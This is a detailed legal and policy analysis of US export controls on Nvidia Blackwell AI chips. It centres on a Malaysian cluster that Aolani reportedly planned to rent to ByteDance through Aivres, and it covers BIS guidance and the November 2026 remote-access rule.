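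INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also leads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. University representatives took part in the talks, but INF Tech signed the contract. By October 2025, workers were installing the racks in Jakarta. INF Tech planned to use them for financial analysis and scientific research such as drug discovery.

Several news reports wrongly placed the chips in China. PC Gamer reported that they had "made their way to China", and Asia Times later cited the Journal for the claim that Aivres's servers were "diverted into China". In the passages that Zero Hedge quotes, the Journal places the chips in a Jakarta data centre "wedged between a private school and an upscale apartment complex". The hardware therefore stayed outside China, as it would under the Malaysian plan. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal.

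All the companies that replied defended their conduct. INF Tech said it did no military research and followed US export rules. Nvidia repeated its general assurance that it clears partners before they receive anything. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation. None of these answers covers Aivres's or the university's part in the deal.

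For anyone checking Aolani, the case raises the question of who introduced ByteDance to whom. Aolani had rented older servers to ByteDance since February 2025, so it may not have needed help finding a customer for the larger cluster. But if Aivres arranged the original introduction, or negotiated with ByteDance directly, it knew who would use the machines and could not later claim to have known only that the buyer was a cloud company. Emails and commission agreements between the three companies would show what part Aivres played.

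Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks in Jakarta, or roughly $3.1 million per rack, while the March reports imply $5 million per rack for Aolani. At Indosat's price, 500 racks would cost about $1.6 billion, over $900 million less than the reports imply. The difference might come from networking, storage and installation, or from higher prices for parts in 2026. The Journal's estimate for Aolani could also be too high. If Aivres's quote for Aolani is much higher than Indosat's price, a lender that has the quote should ask why, because an inflated price is one way to move money out of a project.

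More than a year passed between the Jakarta negotiations and the installation. Blackwell was a new product in mid-2024, so a later order should have taken less time. But a similar delay would help explain why Aolani's chip count in September 2026 was too low to include the whole ByteDance cluster.

### Official action and the companies' replies

Four officials told the New York Times anonymously that US officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, but they did not make clear how far the inquiry had got. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has accused neither Aivres nor RiCloud of wrongdoing. By early December 2026, no report had described charges, a fine or a denial order against Aivres.

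The government listed Inspur Group and then six of its subsidiaries, and in November 2026 it acted against Megaspeed, one of Aivres's main customers. The November notice also covers a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed called Speedmatrix and a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions. BIS cited the risk of diversion. A checker should compare all seven names in the notice with the companies on Aolani's orders, invoices and leases.

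Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to the New York Times. *美媒揭輝達中資夥伴 晶片流向東南亞* (羅, 2026) reports that Aivres did not reply to CBS either. This silence is not a sign of guilt, since companies that expect an investigation often keep quiet on their lawyers' advice. But it leaves lenders without a public statement from Aivres about its owners to compare with the documents.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that the company does not support diversion. He said it sells to well-known partners and works with them to make sure all sales follow US export rules. In the published summaries, he did not address who owns Aivres. Nvidia may know, since it can ask for far more information than a reporter can. A lender could ask Nvidia to confirm in writing when it last checked Aivres's ownership.

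Any action against Aivres would quickly affect Aolani, which would lose any undelivered racks and possibly its deposit. Aolani could also have trouble getting repairs, which are the server maker's job. Its lender can reduce these risks by releasing money only as racks arrive and pass their tests, and by having Aolani find a second server maker that could take over repairs.

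## Whether the deal was lawful under the rules of March 2026

The deal was probably lawful as reported. In March 2026 BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement on Blackwell shipments to a Singapore company's site in Malaysia, and US law did not treat renting out computing power as an export. But this holds only if Aolani owned the racks and had no Chinese parent company, and the public record doesn't prove either. It also depends on what "for" means in a BIS licence requirement, and lawyers could disagree about that.

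The relevant US rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover exports from the US, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", where goods stay in the same foreign country but get a new user or use. Nvidia's AI chips stay under these rules after they leave the US, so an exporter's duties can pass to later owners.

### Shipping Blackwell systems to Malaysia

The regulations as written in March 2026 required a licence for the shipment. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created worldwide licence requirements for advanced AI chips (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau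 of Industry and Security removed it and wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule "has never been enforced".

In practice, an older list of restricted destinations applied in March 2026, and Malaysia wasn't on it. The November 2026 rule supports this, because BIS presented the rule's licence requirement for Malaysia as an addition to existing requirements.

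Aolani may not have a US export licence, and the lack of one would not be evidence of a violation. Tom's Hardware suggested that US regulators had granted "all the required export licenses" for Aolani's older H100 servers, but the same article says that shipments to Malaysia typically needed none. Anyone checking the deal would learn more by asking Aivres for the document in which it classified the racks and explained why it could ship them without a licence.

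A decision not to enforce a rule is also weaker protection than a repeal. Anyone who signed a four-year loan in March 2026 was relying on BIS not to reverse that decision.

### The buyer's headquarters

The buyer's headquarters mattered because, since 17 November 2023, the US has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the chips go to a third country. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5.

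Aolani passes this headquarters test if it is really run from Singapore and no company in China is its ultimate parent. Its Cayman Islands registration doesn't settle the question, because ByteDance's top company is also registered there and has its headquarters in Beijing. A supplier therefore needed to check who controlled Aolani's holding company. K3's investment in ByteDance does not make ByteDance a parent of Aolani.

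The test became stricter in January 2025. Originally, an exporter needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations, where liability is strict, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). Under strict liability, an exporter can break the rule without knowing the facts. If Aolani turned out to have a hidden Chinese parent, Aivres could not defend itself simply by showing that Aolani had lied, although BIS might consider the lie when setting a penalty.

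### Whether ByteDance could have owned the chips

ByteDance could not have owned the cluster without a US licence, in China or in Malaysia.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy for China by considering some licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. But its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the change to Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones. The B200 is more powerful than the H200, so the change didn't help ByteDance get Blackwell chips.

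If ByteDance had bought the racks for a site in Malaysia, the headquarters test would have applied. Buying through a Singapore subsidiary such as Spring would have made no difference, because the test is based on the ultimate parent's headquarters.

### Why ByteDance could rent them

BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence.

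BIS reasoned similarly about software. According to Wiley, the agency generally did not count it as an export when a company let foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. ByteDance would likewise receive results but no chips.

Nvidia's statement that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design" suggests more planning by BIS than the history shows. BIS took its position in 2009, long before anyone rented tens of thousands of chips to train an AI model. Republican Senator Dave McCormick called the result a gap in the law and said BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access, according to Asia Times. McCormick was arguing for a bill to close the gap, so he had a reason to describe it as wide, but his account of the law matches Wiley's.

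Aolani's ownership of the chips was therefore decisive. The rules covered the goods and the company that received them but, with few exceptions, not whoever computed on them. The exporter would need a licence if ByteDance owned the 36,000 chips but not if Aolani did, even if they did the same work for ByteDance in the same building.

A contract naming Aolani as the owner would not settle the matter alone, because how the parties planned to behave also matters. An option to buy the racks, a right to sell them or a right to decide where they went would have given ByteDance some of an owner's powers. If ByteDance's own staff ran the site and held the keys, it might have had possession of the chips without owning them. A transfer to ByteDance inside Malaysia can need a licence, just as a shipment from California can. Aolani's statement that its customers have no claims over the chips covers ownership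 but not physical control.

### What the companies still had to watch for

The companies also had duties that depended on what they knew. The broadest comes from General Prohibition Ten, which bars almost any dealing in a controlled product by someone who knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains. The prohibition covers financing, storing and servicing, so it can apply to a lender, a landlord or a repair firm that never exports anything. For example, a bank that saw emails about moving the racks to China would risk violating it by continuing to lend against the racks.

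The customer's work mattered in one situation. In May 2025 BIS warned that an exporter may need a licence to supply a cloud company if the exporter knows the company will train an AI model for a Chinese customer, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered cloud companies that already had the chips, and Americans who helped with the training. BIS said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for such work even without an export violation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

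No source reports that ByteDance planned military work in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance was not on the US list of military end users, but that list names companies, not particular projects. Aolani should have asked ByteDance what the cluster was for and kept a record of the answer. It did not have to inspect every program ByteDance ran, but it could not ignore signs of military use.

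### The Entity List and Aivres's Chinese shareholder

Neither ByteDance nor Aivres was on the Entity List in March 2026, and none of the coverage reports that Aolani was. It was less clear whether the listing of Inspur Group, which reportedly owned a third of Aivres's parent, also restricted Aivres.

#### Sales inside the United States

Nvidia needed no export licence to deliver parts to Aivres in California, whoever owned Aivres, because a sale inside the United States is not an export. Trade records show Aivres shipping finished machines from the US to Southeast Asia, which is consistent with Nvidia delivering the parts in the US, but they don't show where Nvidia handed them over. If Nvidia delivered some of the parts to a factory abroad, Aivres would have received an export or reexport, and the headquarters test would have applied to Aivres itself. Nvidia would then have needed a licence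 if Aivres's ultimate parent was in China. The delivery addresses on Nvidia's invoices would show whether any parts were delivered abroad.

#### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule would not have applied to Aivres in March 2026 even if Inspur had owned all of it. Under the rule, a company faces the same restrictions as companies on the Entity List if they own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Most coverage of Aivres's ownership compares Inspur's one-third stake with this 50% threshold, and the stake is below it.

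One reason is that the rule wasn't in force in March 2026. BIS issued it in September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November, about six weeks later, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS later extended it through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). During the suspension, the Entity List restricts only the companies and addresses it names, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains.

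The other reason is that the rule covers only foreign affiliates. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) and Kharon, which sells data on sanctions risk, both say it does not apply to companies based in the US. Aivres is a California company, so it would stay outside the rule even if the suspension ended.

When the affiliates rule returns, it would restrict Aivres's parent if the parent is a foreign company and other listed firms own enough of it to bring listed firms' total stake to 50%. Exporters would then need a licence for any deal in which the parent was the purchaser or purchasing agent, two of the roles covered in Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Owning Aivres is not one of those roles, so a checker should look for the parent's name on the orders to Nvidia and on the payments.

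According to Kharon, a company counts as restricted if listed firms own at least half of it, and the same test then applies to its stakes in its own subsidiaries. If listed firms own less than half, the company passes no restriction on to its subsidiaries. Inspur's one-third stake would therefore not make the parent restricted, and the parent would pass no restriction on to its foreign subsidiaries.

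#### Acting for a listed company

Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS treated a listed company's subsidiaries and affiliates as "legally distinct" and did not restrict them "per se", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025). The suspension restored that position, but Aivres still could not lawfully act as a front for Inspur. Kharon reports that BIS also treats significant minority ownership by a listed company as a red flag.

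As a shareholder, Inspur might have received part of Aivres's profit from the Aolani deal, but the Entity List restricts the supply of goods and technology and does not ban such payments. Some US Treasury sanctions do ban payments, so a bank has to check those separately. The deal would have broken the Entity List rules if some of Nvidia's parts, or their controlled technology, had gone to Inspur. Aivres's inventory records would help show whether this happened, because they should account for every tray it bought.

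### The BIS guidance of May 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the headquarters test for the most powerful chips, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce that rule, some exporters wondered whether the test had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that it was still enforcing the test.

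BIS presented the guidance as a clarification of existing law, so an exporter that had supplied a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary in March 2026 could not count on the guidance's later date as a defence. It could argue that the law had been unclear, and the questions BIS received would support that argument. BIS also pointed readers to its procedure for voluntarily reporting violations, which suggests it thought some exporters had got the rule wrong.

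In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers products containing the chips as well as the chips. The guidance therefore covers the racks for Aolani.

| Company | What the guidance confirmed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | It could not receive the chips without a licence, in Malaysia or anywhere else outside the US | Whether chips that it only rents are "for" it |
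| Aolani | It could receive them without a licence if neither it nor its ultimate parent was based in China | Who its ultimate parent is |
| Aivres | Deliveries to it outside the US needed a licence if its ultimate parent was based in China | Whether Inspur, with a reported one-third stake, counts as its ultimate parent |

The guidance may matter most for Aivres, because it sets no percentage for deciding who an ultimate parent is. A stake below 50% is therefore not the automatic defence it would be under the Affiliates Rule. If Inspur is Aivres's parent, as the New York Times and CBS describe it, Nvidia needed a licence for any delivery to Aivres abroad. BIS limited the requirement to destinations outside the United States, so deliveries to Aivres in California stayed lawful. Asia Times summarised the guidance too broadly when it said a licence was required before "selling" to a company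 with such a parent.

BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules to stop using or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells reads this as a sign that such use would not violate General Prohibition Ten. So if Aivres lacked a licence it needed for some racks, Aolani could have kept running them for the time being. The relief covers chips already in use and does not excuse the exporter or allow further shipments.

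### Malaysia's permit rule

In July 2025 Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for high-performance US chips to prevent companies from sending them on to other countries, according to The Decoder. Malaysia's trade ministry said the requirement covered exports, trans-shipments (unloading goods and sending them onwards) and goods in transit. The ministry relied on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before they move certain goods that aren't on Malaysia's control list.

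The rule requires a permit from anyone who sends the chips out of Malaysia or through it. Racks that arrive in Malaysia and stay there are imports, so the reported deal needed no such permit. ByteDance's remote use of the racks didn't need one either, because no chip leaves the country.

The rule would apply to Aolani if it moved racks to another country, such as the Philippines, where it is planning a site. Under the announced wording, even returning a faulty tray to the US for repair would be an export. A checker can therefore ask Aolani for its permits and notices and compare them with its repair records, since any trays it has sent abroad should have paperwork.

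Malaysia's permit for moving a rack is separate from any US licence from BIS, and neither can substitute for the other.

### Whether the chips were "for" ByteDance

The main legal uncertainty is the meaning of "for" in the May 2026 guidance. BIS wrote that its decision not to enforce the worldwide licence requirement does not cover chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If the Malaysian cluster was "for" ByteDance, Aivres would have needed a licence. Because liability is strict, Aivres could not have excused itself by saying that it knew Aolani only as a cloud company.

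On a narrow reading, chips are "for" the company that receives and controls them, which here is Aolani. The 2023 version of the test supports this reading. It applied to chips "destined for" a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and Hogan Lovells gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. Such a provider runs the machines itself, whereas ByteDance would have been a provider's customer. The narrow reading also fits BIS's position since 2009 that selling computing power isn't an export. When BIS extended the rules to large Chinese tenants in November 2026, it called the restriction on remote access a "new control" and a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which suggests that the earlier rules didn't cover those tenants.

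On a broad reading, chips that a cloud company buys to serve a single customer are "for" that customer. BIS used both "to" and "for" in the guidance, and a lawyer could argue that "for" must cover cases that "to" does not, such as when one company takes delivery and another gets the benefit. The reported facts suit this argument unusually well, because a small company was to place a very large order, apparently with one customer in mind. If ByteDance also chose the equipment, paid in advance and took all of the capacity for most of the chips' working life, Aolani would look more like a purchasing agent than a cloud company.

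The two sides also disagree about what BIS believes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the November rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS probably now takes a stricter view of those arrangements than the industry does. An agency's later opinion of its old rules carries some weight, but a court could prefer the rules' text and the opinions companies relied on at the time.

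The narrow reading is stronger for March 2026, because BIS had said for 17 years that it did not regulate cloud computing and had not yet published the guidance. The reading is less safe for later deliveries, because most of the ByteDance order had probably not left the US by the end of February. Aivres may therefore have shipped many of the racks after 31 May, when it could see that the guidance used the word "for".

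The rental contract would show which reading fits the facts better. Aolani's case is stronger if it could move ByteDance to other machines, rent idle chips to someone else and keep the cluster after ByteDance left, and weaker if the order to Aivres depended on ByteDance's approval. A lender should also ask whether Aolani or Aivres described the arrangement to BIS and asked for a written opinion before the racks shipped. No report says either company did.

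## What the US rule of November 2026 changes

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to ship more Blackwell racks to Aolani in Malaysia. If Aolani was already running a large cluster there for ByteDance, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence for it too. Both requirements come from a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule, which is in force while BIS collects comments on it.

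Two tests in the rule matter to this deal:

- The customer test depends on who uses a data centre's computing power. It applies in every foreign country.
- The country test depends on where the chips are going. It applies to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

Another part of the rule concerns factories that make and package chips, and it doesn't affect Aolani. Because of an executive order, BIS now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", so those are the terms to search for in the text.

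### The customer test

Under this test, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power "to or for" a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. For future deals, this ends the argument over whether chips that ByteDance only rents can be "for" it.

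The test covers indirect access, so renting through a reseller would not avoid it. Signing through a foreign subsidiary, as ByteDance did in Norway with Spring, would not avoid it either, because the ultimate parent counts. Assembling the racks abroad doesn't help, because the control still applies to covered US chips built into a foreign-made machine, according to Morrison Foerster.

Since "knowledge" includes having reason to know, the March reports would make it hard for Nvidia and Aivres to claim they couldn't connect Aolani's Malaysian racks with ByteDance. BIS also requires exporters and data centres to check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Aolani could start by getting a signed statement from each customer, but it would also need ownership records, because a name like "Spring" doesn't reveal a connection to ByteDance.

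BIS says it will review applications case by case, which means it presumes neither approval nor refusal. This is oddly mild, because BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to sell even one B200 to ByteDance in China. But BIS also wrote that it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use large numbers of advanced chips remotely, and a licence for 36,000 of them would strengthen that ability. A much smaller cluster with strict conditions would probably have a better chance of approval.

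The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. ByteDance clearly benefits, since TikTok depends on recommendations, but the exemption probably wouldn't cover most of the Malaysian cluster. The Journal reported that the chips were for research and development and for serving customers around the world, and ByteDance's chatbot and video maker are not recommender systems.

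### How much computing power is "significant"

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's peak speed. It is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By Nvidia's published speeds, a B200 in a GB200 NVL72 can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The threshold in racks is therefore:

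- 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips
- 300 ÷ 72 = 4.2 racks

This matches press reports of a threshold near four racks. The 500-rack cluster would have a TPP of 1.44 billion, or 120 times the threshold.

That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure for the B200. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on the H200 in January, it put that older, slower chip below 21,000 TPP. Even if a B200 had a TPP of only 21,000, the cluster would be 63 times over the threshold.

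Aolani's older lease of H100s to ByteDance may also exceed the rule's threshold. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, reach the threshold. Aolani may have had two or three thousand chips in March. If ByteDance was renting even half of those, the H100 lease would probably need a licence even without the Blackwell plan.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as a whole. Aolani plans several sites in Malaysia, and if it wants BIS to count them separately, it will have to show that they operate independently.

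Small rentals can continue. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing "materially" but doesn't entirely overturn it. The customer test also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because delivering a chip there is not an export.

### The country test

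The country test applies whoever the customer is, so a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five countries even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The licence requirement exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a Malaysian site without this licence, as long as somebody files the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan. Aolani can't, because it is a Singapore company. This gives its American competitors a large advantage in Malaysia, although they too need a licence if they serve ByteDance above the threshold.

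The requirement also covers transfers within each country, which should worry Aolani's lenders. If Aolani stopped paying and a lender seized its racks, the lender would need a US licence to sell them to another Malaysian operator, unless the buyer qualified for the American exclusion. Having fewer possible buyers usually lowers the price, so a lender should now value the racks below similar racks in a country outside the rule.

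The governments of the five countries have their own reason to enforce the rule, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions and further limits on chip exports. Malaysia's existing permit rule would not be enough to prevent evasion, because it applies only when chips leave or pass through the country.

### What happens to the ByteDance cluster

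The cluster's position depends on how far Aolani had got by 19 November 2026, which isn't public. Different racks could be at different stages.

| Racks on 19 November | What the companies need |
|---|---|
| Already running for ByteDance, above the threshold | A licence by 17 February 2027 for the service to continue |
| Installed, but idle or rented to others | Nothing for their current use, but a licence before ByteDance's share passes the threshold |
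| On their way to Malaysia | Possibly nothing, if the shipment meets the conditions of a 30-day grace period |
| Not yet shipped | A licence under the country test, and one under the customer test if the racks are for ByteDance |

The second row shows how BIS can control chips that are already abroad. If Aolani starts giving ByteDance a significant amount of computing power on chips Aolani already has, that counts as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

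BIS set a deadline of 90 days for services that were already running. It wrote that a data centre without a licence by then would "face future export restrictions". The threat is oddly indirect, probably because continuing an existing service may not involve a new transfer that BIS could punish.

The threat is still serious for Aolani. If it keeps ByteDance as a customer without a licence, BIS could stop the 22,000 new chips and Aolani could lose its expansion. The deadline is for obtaining the licence, not applying for it, so an application in late January would leave BIS only about three weeks to decide.

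The rule doesn't cancel Aolani's contract with ByteDance or require anyone to switch the machines off. Aolani could apply for a licence or cut ByteDance down to four racks, which hold 288 chips and have a TPP of 11.5 million, just under the threshold. It would then need tenants for the other 496 racks. Nvidia's sellers reportedly refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, so they might object even to four racks.

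Aolani shouldn't rely on the relief that BIS gave "bona fide" data-centre operators in May 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS didn't define the term, and the relief concerned the older headquarters test. It would be hard to argue that the relief covers a service for which BIS has since set a deadline.

Spare fans, cables and power supplies are not advanced chips, so neither test covers them. But a replacement computing tray contains four Blackwell chips, and sending one to Malaysia is a new export of controlled goods. A 500-rack cluster would need many replacement trays over a working life of several years. If the licence covered only the original racks, Aolani's cluster would slowly shrink, so the application should include replacements.

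### What happens to Aolani's new sites

Perhaps 12,000 of the 22,000 new chips are for Malaysia, and every one of those that hadn't left by 19 November now needs a licence under the country test. Promising to have no Chinese customers would remove the need for a second licence, but not for the country-test licence. The promise might make that licence easier to get, because BIS's stated concern about Malaysia is diversion, and an operator with well-known customers and a good inventory is a lower risk.

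The larger expansion in Malaysia is less urgent because Aolani has signed only letters of intent for the space. Any leases it signs should make rent conditional on receiving the chip licences. Otherwise it could owe rent on hundreds of megawatts of empty buildings.

The Philippine site is in a much better position because the Philippines is not one of the five countries. Under the country test, a supplier can ship the first 10,000 or so chips there without a licence. Aolani's headquarters in Singapore shouldn't change this, since the test depends on where the goods go. The older headquarters test still applies, so Aolani must not have a Chinese ultimate parent.

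Moving ByteDance to the Philippines wouldn't solve Aolani's problem. The customer test applies there too, and Blackwell Ultra chips are faster than B200s, so it would take fewer of them to reach the threshold. Moving racks from Malaysia would be a reexport, so Aolani would have to check the US rules and get a Malaysian permit. If many operators moved to the Philippines at once, the Commerce Secretary could add the country to the list.

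### Questions to put to BIS

The rule settles the main points for a 500-rack cluster. It is harder to apply to smaller or mixed clusters, and a company in that position should get a written answer from BIS before relying on its own reading.

- Does an operator add its Chinese customers together? In its summary of the customer test, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity", but Morrison Foerster describes power for "companies". If twenty customers rent 50 B200s each, none is near the threshold, but together they have more than three times as much as it allows. The cautious approach is to add them.
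- How does BIS count shared time? TPP measures the size of a machine and not how long someone uses it. A customer that used 400 B200s for one afternoon would seem to be over the threshold, while one that used 200 all year would be under it.
- What if only part of a cluster runs a recommender system? Aolani would want to leave that part out of the count, but it would need a way to prove what ByteDance was running.
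- Can a supplier use an existing licence exception for replacement parts? The export regulations have one for replacing failed parts one for one, but exceptions often don't apply to controls based on the end use.
- Is a tenant an "end user"? Morrison Foerster says the American exclusion covers end users as well as the companies that receive the goods. Aolani could argue that chips for its San Francisco customer FriendliAI are therefore exempt. But if renting makes FriendliAI the end user, it would have made ByteDance one too, and Aolani's defence of the March deal depends on ByteDance being only a customer for a service.

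Companies can also raise these questions in public comments, which BIS accepts until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster particularly recommends commenting on the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. The deadline for existing services comes only four weeks after the comment period ends, so companies may have to decide before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

### How the rule came about

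The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that they had never seen this before.

The rule's unusual authorship followed a dispute inside the administration over Megaspeed. In the week before the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, Tang reported. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, calls the rule Bessent's "Commerce coup" and the biggest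 move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shortly before the rule made the issue harder to postpone. Nvidia's board brought him back less than two weeks later. Within hours, Commerce moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*.

That listing is much stricter than the November rule. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that it covers all goods under the export regulations, with no minimum amount, and that BIS will refuse licenses by default. Besides Megaspeed, Apex and Speedmatrix, the listing names MSFusion, Swiftdata, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand), but not Aolani or Aivres. BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred.

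The rule's origin makes Aolani's next few months harder to predict. The BIS staff who answer questions about the rule did not write it, and the balance between Treasury and Commerce could shift again. Rhodium thinks Trump will most likely never fully commit to either strict controls or a deal with China. A lender should therefore not assume that the policy behind a licence or a refusal will last as long as the loan.

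### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the same problem for longer. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export controls to remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, two months before the Journal's report on ByteDance.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. That could well happen, since the House vote was so one-sided.

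The rule hasn't made the bill redundant, because the bill would let BIS control access itself. Currently, BIS controls the chips and uses its power over each export or transfer to influence who may rent them. The bill would matter most for a cluster that was already serving ByteDance before the rule, because BIS can't easily point to a new transfer there.

The bill would also give the policy a firmer legal basis. A company challenging the rule in court could quote Senator McCormick's view that BIS had no authority over remote access, and BIS would presumably answer that it is still regulating chips. The bill would settle that dispute if it became law, but it would not itself set a threshold or a list of countries, so operators would still depend on BIS for the details.

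Senators are working on other bills too. Tang lists proposals to let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, to have the Commerce Department track the chips, and to push allies to match US limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers.

### The argument over renting chips to Chinese companies

Supporters of the rule think that renting chips defeats the purpose of the export ban. The US cares less about where a chip is than about what someone can do with it, and a company that rents chips can train the same model as one that owns them. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said it would help protect America's lead in AI.

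Nvidia's defence that the rules allowed such clouds by design no longer holds for large Chinese tenants, and it never justified keeping the law unchanged. Huang's broader market argument, as Rhodium summarises it, is that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner and waste a chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American computing power.

For the US, renting out chips has an advantage over selling them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer. The November rule is an example. But the customer keeps every model it trained before the cut-off. The US also has to know who the customers are before it can cut them off, and ByteDance's partly hidden role at Nscale suggests that it often wouldn't know.

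ByteDance has reportedly shifted part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese chips, which is some early evidence for Huang's side. It isn't clear how much of the shift the rule caused, because Beijing was already pressing for a switch to Chinese chips.

Rhodium estimated how the AI computing power installed in the US would compare with the total available to Chinese firms under two policies. In the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the giant US cloud companies. In the second, the US strictly enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200s for China. The table gives the American lead in 2030 as a multiple of China's computing power.

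| Policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

In the table, strict enforcement gives the US a larger lead whether China's chip industry grows slowly or quickly. But this comparison assumes that the policy doesn't affect how fast the industry grows, which Huang disputes. If he is right that strict controls would turn slow growth into quick growth, the choice is between looser enforcement with slow growth and strict enforcement with quick growth, and the US lead in 2030 is fivefold in both cases.

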